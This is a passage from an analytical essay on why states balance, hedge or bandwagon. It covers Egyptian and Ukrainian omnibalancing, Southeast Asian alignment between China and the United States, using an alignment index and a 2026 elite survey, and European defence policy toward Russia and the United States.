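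In July 1972 Sadat expelled most of the Soviet advisers while Israel still occupied Egyptian land. Barnett and Levy attribute this partly to pressure at home and partly to Sadat's temperament, and think any Egyptian leader would by then have needed more money from outside. Hafez Ismail, Sadat's national security adviser, told Barnett instead that Sadat wanted to show Washington he was ready to talk, and that the army now planned only a limited crossing of the Suez Canal, for which it already had most of the weapons. Sadat lost little by the expulsion. Soviet leaders feared losing their position in the region and sent more arms, oil states bought Soviet weapons for Egypt, and $500 million in aid arrived as soon as the 1973 war began.

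The study explains convincingly why Egypt relied so heavily on foreign money. It is less convincing on why Egypt needed an ally at all, because any government that had lost most of its weapons to a neighbour would have looked for a supplier. Egypt is also a poor case for separating domestic from foreign threats. Much of the anger of 1972 was about Israel's occupation, so the quickest way for Sadat to protect himself at home was to do something about Israel.

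### Why weak states cannot simply copy strong ones

Balance-of-power theory predicts that threatened states will copy the methods of the most successful military power. In 2006 Jeffrey Taliaferro, an American political scientist, asked why many of them copy late, partially or not at all. He argued that a foreign threat gives a state a reason to copy, but its "state power", the ability to extract money, labour and soldiers from society, determines whether it can. That ability depends on the state's institutions, nationalism and ideology. He illustrated the argument with six great powers over three hundred years.

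A state that can extract a lot of resources from its society and is in serious danger will copy the leading power's methods, because they are proven and so the quickest remedy. A state that can extract as much but is fairly safe can experiment with new methods. A state that can extract little will struggle to do either, however great the danger.

Japan and China faced Western powers with better armies and ships in the late nineteenth century. In 1873 Japan's new government introduced conscription and a national land tax. Both provoked revolts, and in 1877 the conscript army put down the most serious one, led by former samurai. In China, regional officials raised and paid for much of the new army and navy, and the court could not easily combine their forces. When the two countries went to war in 1894, China's northern fleet fought almost alone and lost.

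Taliaferro explains what a state is able to do, and David what a ruler is willing to do. The two are related because a ruler can build up extraction capacity only by making demands on people who may resist, and an insecure ruler has the most to lose from trying. Foreign aid lets him skip this step. Taliaferro counts Egypt's adoption of Soviet doctrine and organisation after 1967 as genuine copying, which means that a patron can make up for some of what a state cannot extract. But the patron then controls the supply of spare parts. Barnett and Levy, citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, add that a ruler who gets his army from abroad never has to bargain with his subjects for it, and so never wins their consent.

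### Buying a ruler's acquiescence

A dominant power can take advantage of this at modest cost, because keeping one ruler and his officers in place is much cheaper than compensating a whole country for giving up its independence in foreign policy. The power can give the ruler money and weapons to pass on to the people he depends on. It can also recognize him after a disputed election or a coup, or protect him by sending troops or police when crowds gather. In return it gets bases, votes or silence, and the ruler has no reason to join a coalition against it.

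The United States replaced the Soviet Union as Egypt's main patron in the 1970s. Egypt signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979, and since the 1980s it has received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. In 2013 the army overthrew Mohamed Morsi, Egypt's first freely elected president. American law bars most aid to a government installed by a military coup, but the Obama administration declined to say whether there had been one. It held back some major weapons and released them in 2015. The new president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, thus received both money and a form of recognition from the United States.

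American aid probably did more to keep Egypt's policy in place than to create it, because it gave the officers who could remove a president a stake in good relations with the United States. Egypt had reasons besides the aid to sign the treaty with Israel, which returned the Sinai peninsula and spared it another war. An elected government that did not fear its army might have signed it too.

A ruler threatened at home may value foreign recognition as much as money. Nakamura (2011), in *Who Protects Me from Whom?*, recounts how President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine turned to Russia in early 2001, after a scandal linked him to the disappearance of the journalist Georgiy Gongadze. He obtained a 52-point plan for military cooperation and, after a meeting on 12 February, pledges on energy, industry and technology. Russia was no less powerful or able to threaten Ukraine than a year earlier, but Kuchma's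 own position had changed.

Rulers can also exploit a patron's help against domestic enemies. Small Wars Journal, an online military magazine, cites the Uzbek journalist Yadgor Norbutayev, who accused his country's security services of inventing Islamist invasions to get American military support. A ruler who accepts rescue may not stay obedient either. In January 2022 some 2,500 Russian-led troops helped President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan through a wave of riots. That June, sitting beside Vladimir Putin in St Petersburg, he refused to recognise the breakaway republics that Russia backed in eastern Ukraine. According to the Geopolitical Monitor, Central Asian governments remain fairly open to Russian leadership on security while they diversify their economies. A patron can more easily get a ruler not to oppose it than to actively support it.

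### Ruler or country?

Omnibalancing is hard to test because policies that protect a country often protect its ruler too. Barnett and Levy define political stability to include the survival of both the state and its leaders, so their study cannot separate the two. Evidence for David's theory has to come from cases where the interests of the state and its ruler diverge, or where one changes and the other does not.

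Uzbekistan in 2005 is an example. It had hosted an American air base since 2001, which brought in money and gave it some independence from Russia. In May 2005 its troops shot hundreds of people, most of them unarmed, in the city of Andijan. When the United States called for an international inquiry, President Islam Karimov told the Americans to leave, and in November he signed an alliance with Russia, which had supported his account. By Walt's measures Russia was the more dangerous of the two powers, since it was closer and had ruled the country until 1991, but it would not press Karimov about Andijan. He may have believed that American pressure would bring disorder to the whole country, but he also had an obvious personal reason to believe it.

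Miller's *Sources of Inter-State Alignments* compares Uzbekistan and Ukraine and finds that domestic threats to a leader moved him toward Russia more strongly than economic dependence on Russia did. Where both were low, leaders tended to favour independence, sometimes against Russia. Miller counts electoral opponents as threats, along with rebels and plotters. This broader definition fits Ukraine better than David's emphasis on violence, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because nearly every leader has opponents.

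A statistical test gives omnibalancing mixed support. Nakamura examined about 5,000 leader-years in developing countries from 1945 to 2001 to see what preceded new alliances. Foreign threats had no detectable effect. Each step up an index of "revolutionary" threats at home raised the odds of a new alliance by roughly 24 percent, as David would expect, but each step up an index of "political" threats lowered them by about a third. Nakamura suggests that rulers let unrest grow until it will attract foreign arms. A simpler explanation seems to be that a foreign army is of little use against strikes. The categories are also unclear. Nakamura lists coups under revolutionary threats in one place and under political threats in another, which matters because coups are central to David's argument. The test also counts only formal alliances, so it misses deals like Kuchma's.

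The same study found that leaders with a defence pact had about a 20 percent lower risk of losing office, but the identity of the ally mattered more. The risk was about 35 percent lower for leaders allied with the Soviet Union or Russia, and about 38 percent higher for those allied with the United States. Nakamura argues that this is because American training and contacts encourage democratisation. If so, an insecure dictator should be wary of American protection. But great powers may prefer allies whose rulers already look durable, so the figures do not show that alliances keep rulers in office.

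### Insecure rulers who pick a fight

A ruler in trouble at home might look for an enemy abroad instead of a patron, though Nasser looked for both. According to the Country Studies handbook on Egypt, much of his regime's legitimacy came from Arab admiration for his defiance, and his position as the leading Arab won aid from both East and West. That position also drew him into Yemen's civil war in 1962, at great cost. Sadat went to war in 1973 partly to escape discontent at home, and the war restored his standing.

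The evidence is mixed. Nakamura found that leaders who faced foreign threats were less likely to lose office, which fits the idea that people rally to a government under attack. But Taylor Fravel, a specialist on Chinese strategy, found in 2005 that China's leaders were more willing to compromise in territorial disputes when they faced unrest at home, because they wanted their neighbours' help in controlling the borderlands.

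A ruler's choice probably depends on what he needs and whom he would be confronting. The Chinese leaders Fravel studied needed their neighbours' cooperation, while Sadat needed a success against Israel. Confronting a dominant power is unlikely to succeed and may lead that power to help the ruler's opponents. So an insecure ruler may well denounce the dominant power in speeches but is unlikely to spend scarce money on balancing against it militarily.

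### Elected leaders close to defeat

An elected leader who fears losing the next election also has a reason to put his own survival first. Drezner, in *How Much Omnibalancing Will There Be in 2024?*, argued that polarisation had made this more likely in the United States, because each party may come to fear the other more than a foreign rival. His version of omnibalancing includes the opposition party, which may prefer a foreign setback if the governing party will be blamed for it. His test was President Biden's August 2023 request to Congress for more aid to Ukraine, which Republicans tied to border security. Most senators of both parties wanted to help Ukraine, but many Republicans also wanted the border to remain a disputed issue at the election.

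The border deal collapsed in February 2024, after Donald Trump opposed it. Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine in April without the deal, though more House Republicans voted against the aid than for it. Partisan interest delayed the aid for months but did not prevent it. Some of those who voted no also thought the aid was a mistake, a reason unrelated to omnibalancing.

Elected leaders usually have less at stake. Goemans, in *Putin's Peers*, contrasts the western successor states of the Soviet Union, most of which built institutions that guarantee a fallen leader a safe retirement, with those further east, most of which became personal dictatorships. A leader who expects a safe retirement has little reason to trade away the country's foreign policy to stay in office. Kuchma was an elected president without that assurance, and he behaved much as David's theory predicts. Ukrainian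 prosecutors charged him over the Gongadze case in 2011, but a court threw out the charges that December.

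## Southeast Asian states between China and the United States

Scholars have debated hedging in Southeast Asia more than in any other region. China borders three of the region's countries, claims most of the South China Sea, and is the region's largest trading partner. The United States has treaty alliances with the Philippines and Thailand and sends its navy through the disputed waters. By Walt's reasoning, the small neighbours of a large and growing power have good reason to resist it, and Southeast Asian states also have a possible protector in the United States.

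David Kang, an American political scientist, argued in *Getting Asia Wrong* (2003) that Asian states were not balancing China and that some were moving closer to it. Many Western scholars had expected arms races and shifting alliances in Asia after the Cold War. Kang thought they had generalised from European history, in which states of similar strength fought one another for centuries. In East Asia before the nineteenth century, China was far stronger than its neighbours. Most of them acknowledged its higher rank, and China largely left them to govern themselves. Kang argued that the region is more stable when China is strong than when it is weak. The political scientist Amitav Acharya replied that modern Asian states value their sovereign equality too much to return to such an order, and that trading with China while keeping American military ties is not bandwagoning.

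Evelyn Goh described a more deliberate strategy in her 2005 study of the region and in *Great Powers and Hierarchical Order in Southeast Asia* (2007/08). She argued that Southeast Asian governments tried to involve all the great powers in enough meetings, treaties and trade deals to give each a stake in the region's stability, which she called "omni-enmeshment". They also tried to offset any one power's influence with that of the others. Their main instrument was the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose security forum has brought together American, Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Indian ministers since the 1990s. They wanted a regional hierarchy with the United States at the top, China below it, and Japan and India below China.

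Kang and Goh agree that the region was not balancing. Kang's account implies that if the United States pulls back, China's neighbours would adjust to Chinese leadership without much trouble, whereas Goh's implies that they would lose the outside power that made it safe to welcome China.

### Five countries on one scale

The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Anatomy of Choice Alignment Index*, a project led by the political scientists Yuen Foong Khong and Joseph Chinyong Liow, is the most systematic attempt to measure where each government stands. It scores ten countries from 1995 to 2024 on a scale from 0 (complete alignment with China) to 100 (complete alignment with the United States). Each country's score is the average of twenty indicators, four in each of five fields: diplomacy, defence, economics, soft power and signalling (the friendly and hostile messages that governments send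 each other).

Most indicators measure the American share of a country's combined dealings with the United States and China. In an example from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Description of the AOCAI Index*, a country that imports $3 billion from the United States and $9 billion from China scores 3/(3 + 9), or 25 out of 100, on imports. The researchers reverse the fraction for hostile acts and messages, so Chinese harassment moves a country toward the American end. They treat scores from 45 to 55 as hedging or non-alignment. The table gives average scores for 2010–2024 and, for comparison, the overall score for 1995–2009.

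| Country | Defence | Economics | Signalling | Overall, 1995–2009 | Overall, 2010–2024 | Conduct in the South China Sea |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philippines | 87 | 39 | 58 | 64 | 60 | Claimant; openly confronts China since 2023 |
| Singapore | 72 | 46 | 42 | 54 | 48 | No claim; defends the law of the sea |
| Malaysia | 77 | 39 | 39 | 52 | 47 | Claimant; protests quietly and keeps drilling |
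| Vietnam | 62 | 33 | 55 | 41 | 45 | Claimant; protests and enlarges its islands |
| Cambodia | 45 | 26 | 30 | 43 | 33 | No claim; has shielded China in ASEAN |

Malaysia's middling score combines widely spread values, and Kuik identifies three contradictions behind it. Malaysia calls itself non-aligned but has built strong military partnerships with Western powers. It worries more than it used to about Chinese ships near its waters, yet has developed closer defence ties with China since the 2010s. It openly criticised AUKUS, the 2021 pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, but kept expanding military cooperation with all three members. In line with his general model, Kuik attributes Malaysia's refusal to take sides to uncertainty abroad and the contradictions to domestic politics.

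Malaysia also mixes resistance with restraint towards China at sea. Its state oil company drills for gas in waters that China claims, while Chinese coastguard ships patrol nearby. The government usually complains in private, though it summoned the Chinese ambassador in 2021 after sixteen Chinese military aircraft flew close to the coast of Borneo. Malaysia kept this policy through four changes of prime minister between 2018 and 2022, which fits Kuik's claim that a change of government alters the form of a country's hedging without ending it.

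Singapore has closer military ties with the United States and no territorial dispute with China. American warships and patrol aircraft operate from its bases under an agreement the two governments renewed in 2019. On the index it scores 98 for arms supplies and 83 for investment over the thirty years, but only 33 for exports, because it sells far more to China. Its leaders say they do not want to choose between the two powers, but they defend international law even when that annoys Beijing. In late 2016, a few months after Singapore had spoken up for a tribunal ruling against China's maritime claims, customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine of its armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan, and returned them two months later. Singapore's closeness to the United States has caused it fairly minor trouble with China.

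Vietnam is the only one of the ten countries whose overall score moved toward the United States. It fought a border war with China in 1979, and in 2014 China placed an oil rig in waters that Vietnam claims, which led to months of collisions between the two countries' ships. Vietnam's official statements remain mild. It rules out alliances, foreign bases and siding with one country against another, and it waited until 2023 to give the United States the top partnership rank that it had given China fifteen years earlier. Three months later it received Chinese leader Xi Jinping and agreed to join his "community with a shared future". But since 2021 it has also dredged huge amounts of sand to enlarge its outposts in the Spratly Islands. The dredging is a modest form of internal balancing, which Vietnam combines with diplomacy that gives China little to object to.

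By these figures, Cambodia is not hedging. Its economic score fell by 31 points between the two periods, mostly because of Chinese loans and investment. China also paid to expand Cambodia's naval base at Ream. In 2012, when Cambodia chaired ASEAN, the foreign ministers failed for the first time to issue a joint statement because Cambodia rejected wording on the South China Sea that the Philippines and Vietnam wanted.

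*Southeast Asia Is Starting to Choose*, a 2025 article by Khong and Liow, traces Cambodia's alignment with China to domestic politics. The United States suspended aid after Hun Sen seized full power in a 1997 coup, and later criticised his record on corruption and human rights. His government came to see Washington as a threat to its survival, while China offered support and little criticism. This resembles David's omnibalancing. But Cambodia is also poor and has no maritime dispute with China, so even a ruler secure at home might have accepted Chinese money.

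These governments' statements about their own policies are weaker evidence than their actions. Kuik, in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, points out that almost no government describes its policy as hedging, because the word sounds two-faced and because announcing a precaution would signal distrust of the other power. He also notes that Australia, which claims nothing in the South China Sea, balances against China, while Malaysia and Vietnam, which have claims there, do not. A direct dispute with China is evidently not enough to make a state balance.

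### The Philippines under Duterte and Marcos

The Philippines comes closer than any other case to an experiment, because its policy toward China changed sharply while the dispute stayed the same. In July 2016, in a case brought by President Benigno Aquino's government, an international tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for the historic rights it claimed across most of the South China Sea. Rodrigo Duterte, who had succeeded Aquino twelve days earlier, put the ruling aside. That October he announced a "separation" from the United States while visiting Beijing, and came home with Chinese promises of about $24 billion in loans and investment, most of which never arrived.

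China did not reduce its pressure at sea in return. A Chinese vessel sank an anchored Filipino fishing boat in 2019 and left its 22 crew in the water, and some 200 Chinese vessels gathered at Whitsun Reef in 2021. Duterte mostly played these incidents down. Ferdinand Marcos Jr. succeeded him in June 2022, and by the following spring had given American forces access to four more bases, for a total of nine. His coastguard began to publish videos of Chinese ships ramming the coastguard's boats and firing water cannon at them. In 2024 his government signed an agreement that lets Japanese troops train in the Philippines.

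The two presidents faced China over the same disputed reefs and had the same 1951 defence treaty with the United States, so Chinese pressure alone cannot explain what either did. Duterte's reasons were partly personal. His campaign against drugs killed thousands of people, and American officials condemned it while China did not. In February 2020, after the United States cancelled the visa of a senator who had run the campaign as police chief, Duterte gave notice that he would end the agreement under which American troops visit. He was popular and faced no serious danger of a coup, so resentment and the hope of Chinese money explain his policy better than fear of losing power.

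The experiment is imperfect because Duterte had begun to reverse his policy before he left office. He defended the tribunal's ruling at the United Nations in September 2020 and restored the troop agreement in July 2021, which suggests that Chinese conduct and the missing investment were changing even his policy. The American commitment had also become clearer. In 2019 the United States stated that the treaty covers attacks on Philippine forces in the South China Sea, and in Kuik's matrix a more dependable patron makes balancing more likely, whoever is president. Chinese pressure grew too, especially after Marcos took office, though partly in response to his policy. Marcos visited Beijing in January 2023 to improve relations. He announced the new bases on 2 February, four days before a Chinese ship pointed a laser at a Philippine coastguard vessel, so that incident cannot have caused the decision.

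According to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, the Philippines moved toward China under Gloria Arroyo, toward the United States under Aquino, toward China under Duterte and back again under Marcos. Three reversals under four presidents are stronger evidence of domestic causes than a single reversal would be. But the country's defence score in the index rose from 81 to 87 between the two halves of the period, even though the second half includes all six of Duterte's years, and its economic score fell from 69 to 39 under presidents of both leanings. A president could change diplomacy quickly, but the armed forces and businesses carried on much as before.

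It is unclear whether domestic politics could still produce another swing in Philippine policy. Duterte governed when China was a nuisance at sea and a promising source of money. A president who wanted to repeat his policy now would have to explain away several years of videos of confrontations with Chinese ships. If someone with his views wins the 2028 election and still turns toward China, that would be much stronger evidence for domestic causes than the first swing was.

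### How far the region has drifted

Khong and Liow conclude from the index that Southeast Asia is drifting toward China, although its governments insist that they have not chosen between the powers. The average score of the ten countries fell by 5.5 points between 1995–2009 and 2010–2024. For the last decade it is 41, below the hedging range. Interviewed by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2025), Khong gave four causes: rulers who prefer a power that supports their political system, the pull of the Chinese economy, doubts about whether the United States will stay, and nearness to China.

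Some of this drift toward China did not require a government decision. The ten-country average moved 22 points toward China in economics and 10 points in soft power, which includes tourists, visas and cultural institutes. It moved 3 points toward China in defence, did not change in diplomacy, and moved 7 points toward the United States in signalling. Economics and soft power therefore account for more than the whole shift, since the other three fields moved an average of about 1 point toward the United States.

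By the same calculation, Vietnam moved about 13 points toward the United States in diplomacy, defence and signalling combined, the Philippines moved 8, and Malaysia moved 3. Singapore hardly moved, and Cambodia moved 4 points toward China. China's economy grew much faster than America's over these years, so its share of nearly every country's trade would have risen whatever governments wanted. Australia and Japan, which are firmly on the American side, also trade more with China than with the United States.

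Khong would answer that trade cannot be separated from strategy because a country that depends on selling to China will hesitate to offend it. That is plausible in general and may explain Indonesia, whose score fell from 56 to 44 without a move toward the United States in any field. But the economic scores of Vietnam and the Philippines fell by 14 and 31 points while their signalling scores rose by 21 and 16, so dependence on China did not stop this shift toward the United States. The signalling score does count messages received as well as sent, and part of the Philippine rise reflects Chinese hostility.

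The index has other limits, several of which its designers acknowledge. It treats any gain for one power as a loss for the other, although Goh argued that small states try to improve relations with both. It leaves out ties with Japan, Australia, South Korea and India, and so probably understates American influence. A country that buys one small weapon from the United States and none from China in a year counts as fully aligned with the United States on arms that year. The hedging range of 45 to 55 is also a judgement, which the designers defend by saying that it puts countries such as Laos and the Philippines where observers already expected them.

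Countries near the edge of that range are hard to classify. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Anatomy of Choice Alignment Index (AOCAI) Description* (June 2025) left out foreign investment for lack of data, but the current version includes it. Khong and Liow's article put Brunei at 44, on the Chinese side, while the current site scores it at 48 and counts it as a hedger. The direction of each country's movement is more reliable than its category.

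### Tariffs, trade deals and the 2026 survey

The index stops in 2024, just before American policy changed. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on goods from Cambodia (49 percent), Vietnam (46 percent), Malaysia (24 percent), the Philippines (17 percent) and Singapore (10 percent). He soon paused the higher rates. Xi visited Vietnam, Malaysia and Cambodia within two weeks and presented China as the steadier partner.

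All five governments negotiated with the United States instead of retaliating, and by August US tariff rates had fallen to 20 percent for Vietnam and 19 percent for Cambodia and Malaysia. The Philippines also got 19 percent, slightly more than Trump had announced for it in April. In October Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with Trump in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's agreement commits it to match some of the economic security restrictions that the United States imposes on other countries, and the Chinese government protested. That month ASEAN also signed an upgraded trade agreement with China, and leaders met to revive a wider Asian trade pact that includes China but not the United States. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law behind the April tariffs did not authorise them, and the Trump administration turned to other trade laws.

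In the short run, the tariffs forced Malaysia and Cambodia to make some concessions to the United States. Countries that export a great deal to the United States, such as Vietnam, had no real alternative. Once these countries have had time to find other customers, however, the tariffs may well work in China's favour.

American security policy was inconsistent. In Manila in March 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the commitment to the Philippines "ironclad". The United States later signed a defence memorandum with Malaysia and lifted its arms embargo on Cambodia. But the administration also pressed its allies to pay more, and in February 2025 Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, said the region's image of the United States had changed from "liberator to great disruptor to a landlord seeking rent".

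The best-known measure of opinion is a survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore. For the latest edition, *The State of Southeast Asia*, Lin, Martinus and colleagues (2026) questioned 2,008 officials, academics, business people, journalists and staff of civil society and international organisations online between 5 January and 20 February 2026. Asked which power ASEAN should join if it had to pick one, 52.0 percent chose China and 48.0 percent the United States.

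The American share was 57 percent in 2022 and 61 percent in 2023, according to Khong. It fell to 49.5 percent in 2024, when China led for the first time, and was 52.3 percent in 2025, according to the Malay Mail (2026). The researchers finished the 2025 survey before the April tariffs (The Diplomat, 2025), so the tariffs came between the 2025 and 2026 surveys.

Most of the change between those two years came from a few countries.

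| Country | Chose China, 2025 | Chose China, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Vietnam | 26.5% | 40.8% |
| Philippines | 13.6% | 23.2% |
| Malaysia | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| Cambodia | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Support for China fell in six of the ten countries in both regional averages. Singapore accounts for about half of the regional shift, and if its share had not changed, the ten countries would have split almost evenly. The fact that the United States imposed a tariff on Singapore despite their free-trade agreement may have mattered more than the rate. Lin and colleagues chose respondents for their occupation and knowledge rather than at random, and had roughly 150 to 250 in most countries, so differences of a few points mean little. They also weight the countries equally, so Laos influences the average as much as Indonesia does.

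Other answers suggest that respondents were losing confidence in the United States more than they were warming to China. The share who expected relations with the United States to improve fell from 46.0 to 32.8 percent. Joanne Lin, the survey's lead author, notes in Fulcrum's *A Harder Balance to Keep in Southeast Asia* that American leadership under Trump had overtaken the South China Sea as the top geopolitical concern. Trust in the United States, at 44.0 percent, was still slightly higher than trust in China, at 39.8 percent, but both were far behind trust in Japan, at 65.6 percent. Only 6.3 percent of respondents thought ASEAN had to choose between China and the United States. The survey closed before the American war with Iran, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Pushing Southeast Asia Toward China* (2026) argues that the war made matters worse.

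The survey does not measure government policy, and in two countries respondents' preferences differ from it. Malaysia's policy is close to the middle of the index, but 68 percent of its respondents would choose China, many of them probably angry about American support for Israel in Gaza. Cambodia's government is the closest of the five to China, yet 61 percent of its respondents would choose the United States. This difference fits the view that Cambodia's alignment served its rulers more than the wider elite. It may also reflect gratitude for American pressure on Thailand to stop the border fighting with Cambodia in 2025.

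### Insurance, underbalancing or gradual bandwagoning

Scholars interpret these facts in three ways. The most common interpretation is that Southeast Asian states are hedging against risk. Kuik (2026), in *Actively Choosing Not to Choose*, presents neutrality as a deliberate policy. *Unpacking the Drivers of Southeast Asia's Policy towards China*, from the American think tank CSIS, notes that even Laos, usually considered a Chinese client, seeks economic ties with Thailand and aid from Japan when it can get them. This interpretation fits Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam well, because each maintains precautions that China dislikes. It also explains why the Philippines, after deciding to balance against China, still signed military agreements with New Zealand and Canada in 2025, which it would have needed less if it had fully trusted the United States.

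Much of the insurance depends on the United States, which weakens this reading. In the survey, the EU and Japan were the favourite partners for hedging against the rivalry, with 37.7 and 34.2 percent, but neither could replace the American navy.

The same record can also be read as underbalancing. China took Mischief Reef in 1995 and Scarborough Shoal in 2012, both of which the Philippines claims, and then built military bases on artificial islands, while the rival claimants did little together. Malaysia, one of those claimants, spends only about 1 percent of its national income on defence, compared with about 3 percent in Singapore, which has no dispute with China.

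By Schweller's definition, though, a state underbalances only if the aggressor is unappeasable and the state's own effort is needed to stop it. China has taken reefs and harassed ships but has not tried to conquer any of these countries, and neither Malaysia nor Brunei could stop it alone. Free-riding better describes part of the problem. When Filipino sailors hold on to a disputed shoal, they also make it harder for China to push the other claimants, and Malaysia benefits without joining in. The claimants also dispute reefs with one another, and Vietnam and the Philippines did not hold a joint coastguard exercise until 2024. Any failure here is mainly collective, and each government may be acting sensibly.

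The third reading is that the region is bandwagoning without having decided to. Khong and Liow suggest that Indonesia may be "sleepwalking into closer alignment with China" through a series of separate decisions, each reasonable on its own. Liao and Myers (2025) argue in *Beijing's Push for a Sino-Centric Asia is Cracking Southeast Asia's Hedging Game* that China had entrenched itself in the region well before the tariffs. Widian writes in *Shrinking Strategic Space, Not Inevitable Alignment in Southeast Asia* that it is too early to conclude that the region will align tightly with China, even if its room for manoeuvre has narrowed.

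Gradual bandwagoning describes Laos and Myanmar fairly well, and Cambodia until recently. Laos and Myanmar both moved far toward China in trade and in arms, exercises or both. The term fits the maritime states poorly, since their defence ties with the United States have mostly held. Cambodia's renewed interest in Washington since its clashes with Thailand shows that a state can move far toward one power and still turn to the other when it needs something.

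Insurance and bandwagoning, the two readings that matter most for the next few years, predict different responses to a less reliable United States. A government that is insuring itself would spend more on its own defence, look for other partners and hold its position at sea, while one that is bandwagoning would start to give way where it used to resist. Vietnam has kept building in the Spratlys, and the Philippines has kept adding partners. Malaysia is the most important case to watch because it has modest forces, an elite that already prefers China, and gas fields that China wants it to stop developing, though it was still drilling in 2025.

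## Europe's responses to the United States and Russia

Southeast Asian governments can plausibly say that they are too small to balance against China. Size would not explain a weak European response to Russia, because European countries together have about three times Russia's population and many times its wealth. After 1991 Europe faced a dominant United States that did not threaten it. From 2014 it faced a threat from Russia, which was strong but not dominant. Since 2025 the United States, Europe's protector, has been making threats.

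### A counterweight to a friendly power?

In December 1998, at Saint-Malo, Britain and France agreed that the European Union should be able to use military force when NATO, and so the United States, chose not to. A year later the EU's governments promised to develop the ability to send up to 60,000 troops abroad within 60 days and keep them there for a year. They called the project the European Security and Defence Policy. The timing was odd because Europe had seldom been safer and most EU members were already allied with the strongest state in the world.

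In *European Union Security and Defense Policy* (2006), the American political scientist Barry Posen explained the EU's policy with Waltz's balance-of-power theory rather than Walt's balance-of-threat theory. He accepted that European governments saw no imminent threat from the United States, but thought they were balancing its power anyway. In his view, a state without a rival can do as it likes, which makes even its friends uneasy because it may abandon them and they have little say in the world it creates.

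The wars in the former Yugoslavia make this plausible. The Europeans failed to stop the fighting in Bosnia, where the United States at first kept its troops out, and they could do little in the Kosovo crisis of 1998–99 without American aircraft. American officials also treated the project as a challenge. When France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed a small military headquarters of their own in 2003, the American ambassador to NATO called the plan a grave danger to the alliance.

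In *Still Not Pushing Back*, Howorth and Menon (2009) replied that the EU was not balancing against the United States, and criticized the theory and methods of the scholars who thought it was. Brooks and Wohlforth had already offered a simpler explanation, that Europeans wanted to deal with trouble in their own region. A government that only wanted to police the Balkans without waiting for Washington would have asked for the same 60,000 peacekeepers. That force did not reduce American power, and it was neither able nor intended to stop the invasion of Iraq.

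Defence budgets also count against Posen's claim that the Europeans were balancing. The European Defence Agency's *Defence Data 2025-2026* (2026) records large cuts in EU defence spending between 2008 and 2014. Posen does seem to be right about the motive, though. Governments that feared abandonment wanted a modest force of their own as insurance, inside an alliance they intended to keep. In Kuik's terms, this was a light hedge by states that faced no clear threat and had some doubts about their patron. The usual name for the goal, strategic autonomy, fits this reading. Varma (2024), drawing on a French defence White Paper of 1994, defines it as "the capacity to act independently in an interdependent world", which does not require opposing any other state.

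### Trading with the threat

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and backed a war in eastern Ukraine. It was close, well armed and willing to take land, so Walt's theory predicts that Europeans would balance against it. They did so rather slowly. The EU imposed sanctions, and NATO's members promised to move towards spending 2 percent of national income on defence within ten years. In 2017 the alliance stationed four multinational battalions in Poland and the Baltic states. Three allies met the 2 percent target in 2014, and only a handful met it in 2021, when Germany, Europe's largest economy, spent about 1.5 percent.

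Countries near Russia spent a larger share of GDP on defense. Poland and the three Baltic states were at or close to 2 percent by 2018, while Spain, Italy and Belgium were far below it. That pattern is consistent with Walt's balance-of-threat theory, but also with free-riding, since the countries further west could rely on the front-line states and the Americans.

Free-riding does not explain Europe's energy policy, because a free-rider has no reason to become more dependent on the state it needs protection from. In September 2015, eighteen months after the annexation of Crimea, Russia's Gazprom and several European firms agreed to build Nord Stream 2, a second set of gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea to Germany. The German government supported the project and treated it as a commercial matter. By 2021 Russia was supplying about 45 percent of the EU's imported gas and more than half of Germany's.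 Lithuania, which had bought all its gas from Russia, opened a terminal to import gas by ship in 2014, and Poland opened one soon after.

German leaders broadly agreed that trade gave Russia a stake in good relations, and German industry liked the price of Russian gas. Schweller thinks a state needs such consensus to balance against a threat, but German leaders agreed on the wrong policy. EU governments also disagreed about how to deal with Russia. In June 2021 Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron proposed an EU summit with Vladimir Putin, and Poland and the Baltic states helped block it.

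Whether Europe underbalanced Russia depends on what it was supposed to protect. American power would probably have been enough to deter an attack on a NATO member, so low defence budgets were mostly free-riding. But no ally had promised to defend Ukraine, and more European weapons and less money for Russian gas might have changed Putin's calculation. This is the strongest argument that Europe underbalanced, though it assumes that no concession would have satisfied him. The danger was also hard to see at the time, and the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road.

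### What the invasion changed

Germany halted Nord Stream 2 two days before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days after the invasion it announced a €100 billion special fund for its armed forces. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of military alliances for decades, joined NATO. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell to about 19 percent by 2024. That year, 23 of NATO's 32 members met the target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defense, according to the German Marshall Fund (2024).

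The United States raised its forces in Europe from about 80,000 to 100,000 troops in 2022. If European governments had set their defence budgets mainly by how much the Americans were doing, this would have been a reason to spend less. They spent more, which suggests that many had previously underestimated the danger from Russia. They still relied heavily on the United States, which accounted for more than 65 percent of the allies' combined defence spending and 38 percent of their military personnel in 2024, according to the German Marshall Fund.

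The timing of the increase also helps to separate Russia's influence from Donald Trump's. Defence spending by the European allies and Canada rose by more than 19 percent in 2025, for the second year in a row, according to the German broadcaster DW, and the first of those rises came before Trump returned to office. Growth slowed to an estimated 11 percent in 2026, according to Tu.no's *Rapport* (2026), bringing the total to $634 billion, against $850 billion for the United States. The American share of the combined total fell from 64 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025, and the 2026 figures imply about 57 percent. ICDS (2026), an Estonian research centre, calculates that Europe and Canada could outspend the United States by the end of the decade if recent trends continue.

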